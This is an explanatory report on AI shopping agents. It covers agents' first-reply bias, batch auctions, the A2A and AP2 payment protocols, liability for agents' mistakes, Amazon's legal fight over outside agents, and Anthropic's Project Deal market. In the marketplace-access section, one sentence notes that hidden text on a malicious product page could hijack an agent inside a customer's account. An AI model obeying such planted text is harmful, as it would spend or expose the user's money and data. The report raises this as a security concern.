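All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Nobody appears to have published a replication on 2026 models, so the size of the bias today is unknown. The nearest recent evidence is *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much more an AI shopping agent will pay for a product that carries a marketing cue. It found a strong primacy bias, a tendency to favour options that come early. The task was different from Magentic Marketplace, but the result suggests that order still biases agents' choices.

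### Separating the models from the market's rules

Bansal and colleagues suspect that both their own market design and the agents' limitations caused welfare to fall as lists got longer. Their results make it possible to partly separate the two causes.

Losses in the search test ranged from 4.3% to 65.4%. Every model faced the same rules, so that spread must come from the models and their settings. Comparing one model under two kinds of search shows the effect of the rules. GPT-4.1 was close to the best possible result when it received ideal matches and further from it when it had to search by text.

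It is harder to tell how much of the first-proposal bias comes from the models and how much from the market's rules, because the researchers never changed the rule that let buyers' agents read each proposal as it arrived and pay immediately. If the market had held all the proposals and delivered them together, the same models could not have favoured a proposal for arriving first.

They might instead have favoured whichever proposal came first in the batch. The even choices among identical search results suggest that the better models would rarely have done this, but the primacy bias in *A Cue's Hidden Price* suggests that they might have. A marketplace could protect against it by shuffling the batch, as some electoral authorities rotate the order of candidates on ballot papers.

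So the bias probably required both the models' impatience and the rule that let them act on it. Better models could remove the bias. A marketplace operator doesn't control which models its customers bring, but it does control when it delivers proposals.

The simulation probably understates what would happen over time, because its sellers couldn't learn. In a real market, a restaurant that kept losing to faster rivals would spend money on replying sooner. It might stop checking whether it had a free table, or send a hasty proposal and hope to fix it later. Buyers would then get worse offers even if their own agents were patient.

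### How long a buyer should wait

Taking the first reply can be the right choice. Suppose three sellers reply after 1, 3 and 8 seconds, with offers worth 4, 7 and 10 to the buyer. Her agent can take the first reply, or wait 5 or 10 seconds and take the best offer received by then. Which option is best for her depends on how much she loses with each second of waiting.

| The agent's rule | Best offer | Net value if waiting costs 0.5 per second | Net value if waiting costs 1 per second |
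| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the first reply, after 1 second | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Wait 5 seconds | 7 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Wait 10 seconds | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Waiting 10 seconds is the best rule at the lower cost and the worst at the higher cost. If the cost per second is c, taking the first reply gives 4 − c, waiting 5 seconds gives 7 − 5c, and waiting 10 seconds gives 10 − 10c. Waiting 10 seconds is therefore best when c is below 0.6, waiting 5 seconds is best when c is between 0.6 and 0.75, and taking the first reply is best when c is above 0.75.

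A few seconds' delay makes almost no difference to someone booking a holiday, so an agent that takes the first reply serves her badly. Someone who needs a locksmith at midnight may care more about speed, though even then ten seconds rarely matter. Waiting does serious harm mostly when prices change quickly or another buyer might take the last seat.

Fixed waiting times are also wasteful. If the agent knew when the offers would come, it could accept the second one at 3 seconds and keep 4 even at the higher cost, which beats every rule in the table. Without that knowledge, an agent that had dealt with these sellers before could still estimate whether a better offer was likely and stop when the expected improvement no longer justified the wait.

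These sums leave out the sellers' interests. Under the first-reply rule, the third seller gets nothing, even from a buyer who would gladly have waited. That seller may have been slow because its agent was checking real availability, or because it couldn't afford faster computers.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has no standard procedure for inviting several sellers to bid by a common deadline. Its core operations run between one client and one remote agent, so the client has to contact each seller separately and decide for itself when to stop waiting for bids.

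A2A's default of waiting for each call to return can also affect who is heard first. With this default, a developer who writes a simple loop will contact the sellers one after another. Hearing all three would take 12 seconds instead of 8, and the first offer would come from the seller at the top of the list. If the developer contacts them all at once, the first offer comes from the fastest seller. Neither order is based on quality, and the developer may not have thought of how to make the calls as a decision about sellers.

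### Batch auctions and the cost of delay

Financial markets have a well-studied version of this problem. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. When news makes a price offer out of date, fast traders race to accept it before its owner can withdraw it, and a lead of a tiny fraction of a second is enough to win.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two investments that track the S&P 500 share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Brief gaps between the two prices let fast traders make a nearly certain profit. Traders spent heavily on speed, including on a new cable between the two cities that cost about $300 million and saved 3 milliseconds on a round trip. The typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the fastest traders still made about as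 much from each one.

Their remedy was the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. Orders within the same interval count as simultaneous, so traders have to compete on price. If one trader is 0.1 milliseconds faster than another and the interval is 100 milliseconds, that lead matters only when news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of an interval, or about one time in a thousand.

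A marketplace for agents could do something similar by holding proposals for, say, five seconds and then delivering them together. A seller that replied after one second would have no advantage over one that replied after three, and neither would gain by getting faster.

The obvious objection to batching is the delay. A tenth of a second is trivial for a human investor, but the replies in the example are several seconds apart, so a useful batch would have to be much longer. Delays also add up when agents consult other agents. If a travel agent asks a hotel agent, which asks a booking agent, and each waits ten seconds for offers, the traveller waits half a minute. Sellers may also lose sales, because an airline that keeps an offer open for ten seconds may have to hold back a seat it could have sold to someone else.

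With batches, whoever sets the interval decides how fast a seller must reply to be considered. The seller who needs eight seconds is shut out of a five-second batch as completely as under the first-reply rule, and a small hotel whose owner approves each booking by hand would miss a batch of any practical length.

An agent buying a flight or a dinner can wait and compare offers, whereas a stock trader can't turn a continuous exchange into a batch auction alone. Sellers can respond with offers that expire after two seconds, which pressures the buyer to decide before other sellers have replied. A marketplace could prevent this by requiring offers to stay open for a minimum time.

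Waiting harms some buyers much more than others, so it would be better for each request to include the buyer's own deadline than to set a single interval for everybody. Offers would stay open until that deadline, which would default to a few seconds if the buyer didn't choose one. Patient buyers could then compare offers, and hurried ones could still take the first reply. But a long deadline would let buyers hold sellers' stock without paying for it, so the marketplace would need to cap deadlines, and sellers and buyers would probably disagree about where to set the cap.

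## Disputes: what counts as proof and who bears the loss

A buyer's agent may buy the wrong thing, or the seller may fail to deliver. A2A has almost no procedure for either case. AP2, the payment protocol, creates signed evidence of what each side agreed to, but others must decide who pays for a mistake.

### A finished task in A2A

In A2A, the remote agent decides when a task is complete. Suppose the travel company's agent books the wrong date and marks the task "completed". The traveller's agent can't object within that task, because a finished task accepts no more messages, and a request to cancel it returns an error. The core operations in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* include no appeal or refund, and Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a developer reference, lists only four methods for a task: cancel, get, list and subscribe.

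Her agent can complain by sending a new message with the same context identifier and a reference to the old task. The remote agent may then open a new task to fix the booking, but A2A doesn't require it to.

According to A2A's *Life of a Task*, closing tasks permanently lets clients rely on a finished task's record and see which request led to which result. It also makes the record stronger evidence than one that either side could reopen. But A2A has no status for a completed task that somebody disputes, so a marketplace that rated agents by their share of completed tasks would count the wrong date as a success.

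A2A doesn't move money, so it makes sense to leave refunds to another layer.

### Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates

Google released the first version of AP2 in September 2025. It had three kinds of mandate:

- The Intent Mandate describes what the user wants. The shopping agent drafts it in ordinary language and can add conditions, such as a product category or an expiry time.
- The Cart Mandate lists the exact goods, the price and the delivery address. The merchant signs the cart first, as a promise to fulfil the order, and the user then signs to approve it.
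- The Payment Mandate goes to the card network and the issuer, the bank behind the user's card. It shows that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

When the user is present, she sees the final cart on a trusted screen and signs with a key stored on her device. When she is absent, the Intent Mandate takes the place of her approval of the cart. Her agent must first repeat back what it thinks she wants, and she signs that description before leaving it to shop. (The first version described purchases like this but put off full support for them.)

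A merchant that finds the Intent Mandate too vague can insist that the user come back and confirm. In AP2's concert ticket example, three kinds of seat meet the user's conditions, and the merchant can either ask her to pick one or sell her the cheapest. AP2 leaves this decision to the merchant, and the user has no right to insist on being asked. The merchant has to weigh the sales it would lose by asking against the returns it would get by guessing.

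If the buyer disputes the charge, the merchant can send the mandates to an adjudicator, such as the card network, an e-wallet provider or a government agency. The adjudicator decides whether she approved the purchase and whether the merchant delivered it.

Under the first version's principle, accountability should nearly always fall on the user, the merchant or the issuer, and on an AI agent only if a crucial decision by the agent turned out to be wrong. *Agent Payments Protocol* (Mehrotra, 2025), PayPal's announcement of its support for AP2, left out that exception and tied accountability to "the user, merchant or the issuer, and not the agent".

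### The liability table that named nobody

The first version also had a table, introduced as an outline of how liability could be allocated. It listed six scenarios and the evidence relevant to each, but not who would be liable. The last column below is therefore an inference from that evidence and from existing card rules.

| What went wrong | Evidence listed by AP2 | Who would probably pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
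| The user made the purchase but claims it was fraud | Her signed Cart or Intent Mandate | User |
| The agent picked the wrong item and the user approved the cart | The signed cart, which shows the wrong item | User |
| The agent bought something that broke the Intent Mandate | The mismatch between the mandate and the cart | Unclear: the merchant or the agent's developer |
| The merchant took payment and didn't deliver | A valid mandate and payment, with no proof of delivery | Merchant |
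| A thief took over the user's account | Signals from the login and the signing | Usually the issuer |
| An attacker altered the order on its way | A check of the signatures | Unclear, though the signatures should prevent it |

The hardest case is when an agent breaks its instructions while the user is away. The evidence can show that the user didn't ask for the item, which is a reason not to charge her, but it doesn't show whether the merchant or the developer should pay instead. According to AP2, each payment network would write its own liability contracts, and the table was not binding.

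### What version 0.2 changed

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which followed in 2026, has two mandates instead of three. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers how she pays and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each can be open, with conditions for a future purchase, or closed, applying to one specific purchase.

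With the user present, a purchase works like this:

1. The shopping agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs it.
2. The user reviews the order on a trusted screen and signs closed Checkout and Payment Mandates. Both contain a hash of the order, a kind of digital fingerprint, so nobody can attach her payment to a different order.
3. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
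4. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the order and starts the payment.
5. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the user will be absent at the time of purchase, she signs open mandates in advance, naming the key her agent will use. The agent later finds an order, signs the closed mandates itself and presents both sets. The merchant must use ordinary code, not a language model, to check the order against every condition in her open Checkout Mandate.

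This version no longer includes the table of scenarios. It treats how to use the evidence in a dispute, how long to keep it and how to retrieve it as "outside the scope". In AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a card network is still expected to compare the signed Checkout Mandate with the details of the dispute. Leaving the rest out is reasonable, since Google can't write Visa's rules or a country's consumer law.

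The evidence helps buyers as well as merchants. In the earlier example of the refundable fare, the seller's agent kept the only shared record of its own promise. AP2's sample order includes the line "30-day returns", and the merchant signs the order, so it can't plausibly deny the promise later.

But the buyer may not have the evidence. AP2 lists the shopping agent and the merchant as parties that may be able to supply the Checkout Mandate in a dispute, so she would depend on either the company whose agent made the mistake or the merchant she is arguing with. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) says someone may need to verify a mandate months after the purchase, yet AP2 sets no minimum time for keeping one. A rule that the buyer automatically gets a copy would take little work to implement and would be hard to object to.

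The signature may not be hers either. Under one of the two arrangements in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent's provider obtains her consent in its own app and signs the mandate with its own key. Although the provider must keep that key out of the agent's reach, a valid signature proves only that the provider's system recorded her consent. If she says the app never showed her the order, the main evidence against her comes from a company with an interest in the outcome. The other arrangement relies on a credential from an outside issuer, so the evidence is more independent, but she must have such a credential.

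### The wrong shoes

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy running shoes for under $120 and then goes to work. The agent buys tennis shoes for $110, and the merchant ships them.

Under AP2's first version, the signed Intent Mandate would have included a description such as "running shoes under $120". Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* (2026), a compilation that quotes AP2's code, shows that this description was required and a list of specific products was optional. An adjudicator could have compared the description with the order and seen the mistake.

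Version 0.2 makes the mistake harder to see. Her budget goes in the Payment Mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines only two conditions for the Checkout Mandate: which merchants the agent may use and which product IDs it may buy. Its example allows a shoe in "Red Style" or "Blue Style", plus one pair of socks. No standard condition covers "running shoes", so the agent has to turn her request into a list of products before she signs.

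If the tennis shoes aren't on that list, the merchant must refuse the order. If the agent put them on the list by mistake and she approved the list, every check passes. She might well miss the mistake, because a list of model names on a phone doesn't make it obvious which shoes are for tennis.

Product IDs have an advantage over a sentence because code can check them before any money moves, and the merchant doesn't have to guess what the user meant. Developers can also define new conditions, such as a shoe category. But a merchant must treat any condition its software doesn't recognise as failed, so the user may have to approve the order herself. This rule prevents merchants from ignoring her wishes, but it also discourages developers from going beyond the two standard conditions.

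Limiting the set of conditions is a value choice built into the protocol. It protects merchants from arguments about meaning but somewhat disadvantages absent buyers, and reasonable people could prefer to use the sentence instead. A buyer can't make merchants support a condition of her own.

Who bears the loss depends on the question the adjudicator asks. Suppose the buyer could resell the shoes for $60, and returning them to the merchant would cost $20 in postage and handling.

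| Rule | Buyer loses | Merchant loses | Developer loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A valid signature settles it | $50 | 0 | 0 |
| The purchase must satisfy the instruction, and the merchant pays if it doesn't | 0 | $20 | 0 |
| The purchase must satisfy the instruction, and the developer pays if it doesn't | 0 | 0 | $20 |

The signature rule is easy to apply and protects merchants from buyers who change their minds and blame the agent. But it leaves the shoes with someone who doesn't want them, so the total loss is higher in this example. Asking whether the purchase satisfied the instruction protects the buyer, but someone still has to decide whether the merchant or the developer bears the loss.

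The case for making the developer pay is stronger than the case for making the merchant pay. The developer built the software that confused the two kinds of shoe, can test for such errors, and can spread the cost over many users. The merchant did what the order required and may never have seen the instruction. If merchants had to pay for the mistakes of other companies' software, some would refuse orders from agents or raise their prices. Making developers pay would also affect users, who might be charged for the agent or have to answer more questions from it.

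Some cases would be difficult under any rule that takes the buyer's instruction into account. If she runs on roads and the agent bought her trail-running shoes, it would have done what she said but not what she wanted, and somebody would have to decide which counts.

### The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding such cases. Ben Stone, of the company SwarmSync.AI, submitted this Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol in April 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can send to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that has no official standing. The September revision is labeled informational.

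Stone argues that earlier designs treat proof of what an agent did as if it were proof that the agent did what its principal wanted. He cites figures from Kleros, an online arbitration service, where about 40% of cases concern ambiguous specifications rather than whether someone did the work.

His protocol uses code to resolve disputes that can be decided from the record, such as those over a broken signature, an expired authorisation or a purchase outside a limit that software can check. Disputes about meaning and quality, such as an ambiguous request or a product unfit for its purpose, go to arbitrators. Code would resolve the dispute over the tennis shoes only if the mandate included a test it could apply, such as requiring the product's category to be "running".

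An agent can flag a problem, but only its principal can file a dispute. The payment stays in escrow in the meantime. The filing fee is 10% of the purchase price, within limits, and a filer who wins gets it back. Randomly selected arbitrators decide the case, with AI panels handling disputes up to $1,000 and humans handling larger ones. They can release the money to the seller, refund it or split it, and either side can appeal once.

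In Stone's worked example, a small business wants a hotel room in Portland, Oregon, but its agent books a $250 room in Portland, Maine. The mandate didn't specify the state. The panel blames the ambiguity and refunds the business 70%, or $175, leaving the hotel with $75 for a room it was ready to provide. The business also loses half of its $25 fee, so the mistake costs it $87.50.

Stone makes the two principals the only parties to any dispute, so the agent's developer pays nothing. This matches the legal view that an agent carries out a transaction without being a party to it. That view is sound for software, which can't pay a fine, but it doesn't require leaving out the company that supplied the software. Leaving the company out makes the customer and the hotel share the cost of a mistake neither of them made, except to the extent that the customer's request was unclear.

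Some of the protocol's defaults also favour one side. If the buyer doesn't object within the time limit, typically 72 hours, the seller gets the money. In the April draft, the buyer got a refund whenever the arbitrators missed their deadline. Stone's September text recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel instead, so that nobody can win by knocking the arbitrators offline. However, a table in the same document still lists the refund. SwarmSync, Stone's company, selects the pool of arbitrators.

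The scheme works best if people write testable conditions in advance, and they may not. Stone developed the draft with a panel of AI agents, and one of them estimated only a 25% chance that a typical mandate would have adequate conditions. The protocol covers only disputes between US businesses, so the woman with the tennis shoes couldn't use it.

### What card rules and consumer law would do

She could ask her bank for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment unless the merchant successfully contests it. TinyFish's *Four Stories About the Same Purchase* reports that Jack Forestell, a Visa executive, thinks such disputes still depend on whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Here the merchant processed it correctly, but the buyer had intended a different purchase.

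Worldpay, a payment processor, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the issuer generally remains responsible for fraud, but that there is no clear answer to who absorbs the cost when an agent misunderstands an instruction. *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong*, by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, also leaves open whether such cases will count as fraud, user error or something else.

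Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software, notes that card network rules don't make the company running the agent liable for chargebacks. A merchant that loses a dispute loses the sale and also pays a fee. AP2 gives merchants better evidence for contesting chargebacks, which will help them win disputes against dishonest buyers and probably some honest ones.

US law wouldn't help the buyer much. It caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and she gave her agent authority to shop. Debit card protections generally exclude transfers by someone to whom the customer gave the means of payment, although legislators had people in mind, not software. Cardholders can dispute goods that don't match what the merchant agreed to supply, but these shoes match the order. Federal law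 gives no general right to return online purchases, so she would probably depend on the merchant's return policy.

In the EU she could send the shoes back. Consumers there have 14 days after delivery to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. The merchant must refund the price and standard delivery, and she would usually pay the return postage. Nobody has to establish whose mistake it was, so the mandates are largely irrelevant to this case. The right doesn't cover some things an agent might buy, including flights, and hotel rooms and concert tickets for specific dates.

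Under EU payment law, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the provider's record that someone used her card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it. AP2 calls its evidence "non-repudiable", but a court could still ask who controlled the signing key and what the screen showed.

The wording of a mandate could affect the merchant's legal position. In both the US and the EU, a seller can sometimes be liable if goods don't suit a particular purpose that the buyer made known before the sale. The description "running shoes" in an Intent Mandate might have given the merchant notice of the buyer's purpose, but a list of product IDs probably wouldn't have. AP2's policy of sharing as little data as possible protects the buyer's privacy, but here it could weaken her claim.

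A claim against the developer would also be difficult. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for an unwanted purchase. In the US, as in the EU, her claim would depend heavily on the agent's terms of service, which the developer wrote.

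## Marketplace rules: which agents may enter and on what terms

An open protocol gives developers a common way to build agents that can ask to buy something, but a marketplace can refuse the request. A2A has a task status for refusals, "rejected". Marketplaces set the conditions of entry in contracts and company policies, which they can write without consulting the people who want their agents to enter.

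### Two open protocols for buying

The Agentic Commerce Protocol and UCP both standardise how an agent assembles an order and pays a merchant. PPC Land reports that OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, together with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying inside ChatGPT. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* documentation also lists Meta as a creator. Google released UCP in January 2026. In *Under the Hood*, Handa and Gupta (2026) presented it as a common language for shopping services, businesses and payment providers.

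Under both protocols the merchant remains the "merchant of record", the business that takes the payment and whose name appears on the card statement. It also handles refunds and chargebacks, according to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*. OpenAI never takes the money. In the purchase described in OpenAI's *Key concepts*, the shopper picks an item in ChatGPT, and OpenAI prepares a one-time payment request with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The merchant's payment provider turns the request into a token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant to complete the payment.

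With UCP, a merchant publishes a profile of what its systems can do at a fixed address on its website. The protocol lets one checkout offer several payment services. Google's version is narrower for now, because the shopper pays on Google's pages rather than the merchant's, with a card stored in her Google Wallet.

Both sets of promoters tell merchants that they will keep their customers. Google promises that merchants will keep all their customer data, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol's website says that merchants decide which products to sell and how to present them. But Google and OpenAI can also get some of the customer data. If the checkout runs on Google's pages, Google learns what the shopper bought. OpenAI asks merchants to notify ChatGPT when the status of a refund or chargeback changes, so OpenAI can learn that a sale went wrong.

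Neither protocol sets a commission. The merchant pays the usual card-processing fees, and anything it owes the company behind the agent depends on a separate contract. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout with a fee that merchants paid on each completed sale, though the feature has since changed. (Eco's *ACP (Agentic Commerce Protocol) Explained* refers to a "post-Instant-Checkout state".) Because the commission is outside the protocol, a platform can raise it without changing the standard, and the shopper's agent has no standard way to find out the amount.

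The protocols are more open than the platforms that use them. Any agent can call a checkout built on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, but merchants had to apply to take part in Instant Checkout. Before a merchant goes live, OpenAI may also ask for an attestation of compliance as evidence that the merchant handles card data securely. Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center* limits the integration to pilot merchants in the United States. Google has a waiting list for hotels and food businesses, so a hotel could implement UCP correctly and still not appear in Google's assistant.

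Merchants can also refuse, because they run the computers that answer agents' requests and neither protocol requires them to serve every agent. A sale therefore needs the consent of both the merchant and the company that runs the shopper's assistant, and the shopper can't use the protocol to overrule either one.

### Amazon's terms for outside agents

Amazon runs its store's customer accounts, which hold people's orders, addresses and saved cards, and it alone decides which agents may use them.

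Amazon's Agent Terms require an agent to identify itself in every web request and to stay out if Amazon asks it to, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The clause doesn't require Amazon to give a reason. Amazon can block agents that don't comply and close the account of a user who lets such an agent in. Amazon also notified its sellers of similar rules for the software they use. It can disable a seller's tool immediately and without an appeal, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools*.

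eBay's rule concerns how the agent buys. Swipe Insight reports that since 20 February 2026 eBay has banned outside agents that place orders without human review. That would exclude AP2's purchases for an absent user.

| | Agentic Commerce Protocol | UCP on Google | Amazon's store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the seller? | The merchant | The merchant | Amazon or an independent seller |
| Who holds customer data? | The merchant, though the agent's platform learns about the order | The merchant, though Google runs the checkout page | Amazon |
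| Who pays fees? | The merchant pays for card processing and any commission it has agreed to | The merchant pays for card processing and any commission it has agreed to | Independent sellers pay Amazon |
| Who can keep an agent out? | The merchant | The merchant | Amazon |
| Who can keep a merchant out? | The platform that runs the agent | Google | Amazon |

Amazon's block also applies to independent sellers, who account for most of the items sold on its site. A seller who is willing to take orders from any shopper's agent can't opt in for her own products.

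### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. The suit raised the legal question of whether an agent needs the marketplace's permission as well as the shopper's. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud because Comet did not disclose when it was shopping for someone.

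The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, based its decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) on how Comet works. According to the opinion, Comet runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for an item on Amazon, its assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

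Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter the store, and it repeated this afterwards. A browser can send a short label with each request showing that an agent is active. Amazon could have used this label to block the assistant, but Perplexity chose not to send it.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It argued that the assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity itself was entering Amazon's computers. Amazon also had a precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)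 notes that no court had previously applied that rule to AI agents.

Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number without making Apple a visitor to the store. On this view, the assistant is software with no intent apart from its user's. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity had also argued publicly that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

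In March 2026 the district court sided with Amazon, after calling the case close in a tentative ruling. It found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". It issued an injunction that would have stopped Comet's assistant from working on Amazon's site, but the appeals court suspended the order while Perplexity appealed.

At the June hearing, one judge said that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", Stockopedia reports. Another asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

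On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The judges considered the assistant a tool, so the shopper using it was the one who accessed Amazon. They noted that the 2016 decision had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity get in.

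Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Amazon had submitted statements that the assistant might miss the best price or delivery method, but the judges found the link between such mistakes and losing customers too remote. Perplexity pointed out that Amazon's security expert hadn't been able to reproduce all the risks he described.

The ruling was narrower than the headlines suggested. Because the judges decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, they did not decide whose authorisation counts. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or under the hacking law if new facts showed that it controlled the assistant more closely. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. The shopper's permission protected Perplexity from liability under the hacking law, at least for now, but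 it didn't oblige Amazon to admit her agent.

Where an agent's software runs also matters, though few shoppers would know where theirs does. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. An agent that browses from its developer's data centre could therefore face a legal risk that Comet avoided, even if both made the same purchase for the same person.

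### From hacking law to contract

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision strips website owners of control, according to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon's Court Order Was Waiting On*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the decision in place on 10 September.

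Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to the store saw a popup that said "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

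No court appears to have ruled on the contract claims by early December 2026. The accusation about misleading the court could matter a good deal if it proves true, because the August decision depended on the facts then before the judges.

The move to contract shifts some of the pressure onto shoppers, who have agreed to Amazon's conditions and can have their accounts closed for breaking them. Losing an account is much milder than the criminal liability that worried the appeals court, but the threat of it would deter a shopper with years of orders more effectively than a lawsuit against Perplexity would.

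### Should a user's agent have a right to enter?

Amazon says that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares them to food delivery apps, which need the restaurant's agreement. Requiring agreement makes sense for a company that lists thousands of restaurants and takes a cut of each order, but less sense for a friend picking up someone's dinner, which no restaurant would think of forbidding. A shopping agent is like the friend because it acts for one person at a time, and like the delivery app because it is a company's product with a very large number of users.

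The security concerns are real, because an agent inside a customer's account can see her past orders and spend her money, and hidden text on a malicious product page could hijack it. An agent that looks like an ordinary browser is also hard to tell apart from a thief's bot using a stolen password. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods".

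Stores have responsibilities to customers as well. Someone whose agent buys the wrong shoes will probably complain to the shop first. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages and so show people products chosen without regard to their shopping history. This is a weaker reason to block agents, because a shopper who sends one has presumably decided she can do without those pages.

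Supporters of access point out that people already choose the software they use to visit a shop. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, says Comet's assistant is "a tool operated by users, not Perplexity". It also complains that large companies often use the hacking law to bully newcomers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) raises the concern that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who collect information from websites with automated tools.

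Competition is another reason to give outside agents access. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and sells advertising in its search results. An outside agent could ignore the advertising and compare Amazon's price with another shop's. Amazon has an interest in preventing this, though its security concerns may still be real. But as long as it can refuse an agent without giving a reason, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting security or limiting competition.

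Requiring agents to identify themselves and turning away dangerous software are each easy to defend, but the way Amazon combines them penalises honesty. An agent that identifies itself can be blocked in seconds, while a disguised one gets through until someone detects it. Developers would have more reason to identify their agents if doing so gave them some protection against refusal.

EU banking law provides a model. Since 2018, it has required banks to let licensed payment and account services access a customer's account if the customer consents. The services must identify themselves to the bank, which may refuse them only for justified reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. A similar rule for shopping would let Amazon exclude an agent that leaks passwords but not one that only skips the adverts.

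Requiring marketplaces to admit licensed agents would have drawbacks. Somebody would have to license the agents, and Meta could afford the expense more easily than a hobbyist who wrote her own. Marketplaces would have to maintain access for competitors and bear some of the trouble they cause. A customer also has a stronger claim to reach her own money in a bank than to enter a shop.

These costs seem hard to justify for a small shop, since shoppers can go elsewhere if it turns their agents away. They are easier to justify for a marketplace as large as Amazon, where a refusal cuts an agent off from many sellers at once. It is unsettled who would pay for the access. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) lists how money will change hands among the open questions, along with whether shoppers want agents at all.

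### Project Deal: equal rules, unequal agents

Even if every agent were let in on the same terms, some users would still be at a disadvantage. The best evidence is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the full account of the office market in which Claude agents traded people's belongings.

Anthropic recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes and asked, among other things, how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then traded for a week on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software called on them at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard identical to one its buyer already owned.

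The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person was randomly assigned either Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, with equal probability. Participants did not know about this difference, and everyone had the same budget and followed the same procedure.

People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the mean price, $20.05. Some gaps were much larger. The same broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

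Instructions made little difference. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard had set higher asking prices, and once the researchers adjusted for those prices, the instruction had no statistically significant effect. Buyers who gave it didn't pay less either. In this market, at least, people with weaker models could not compensate by telling their agents to be tougher.

The people who did worse mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. If they had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that favourable to Opus would have come up about one time in six.

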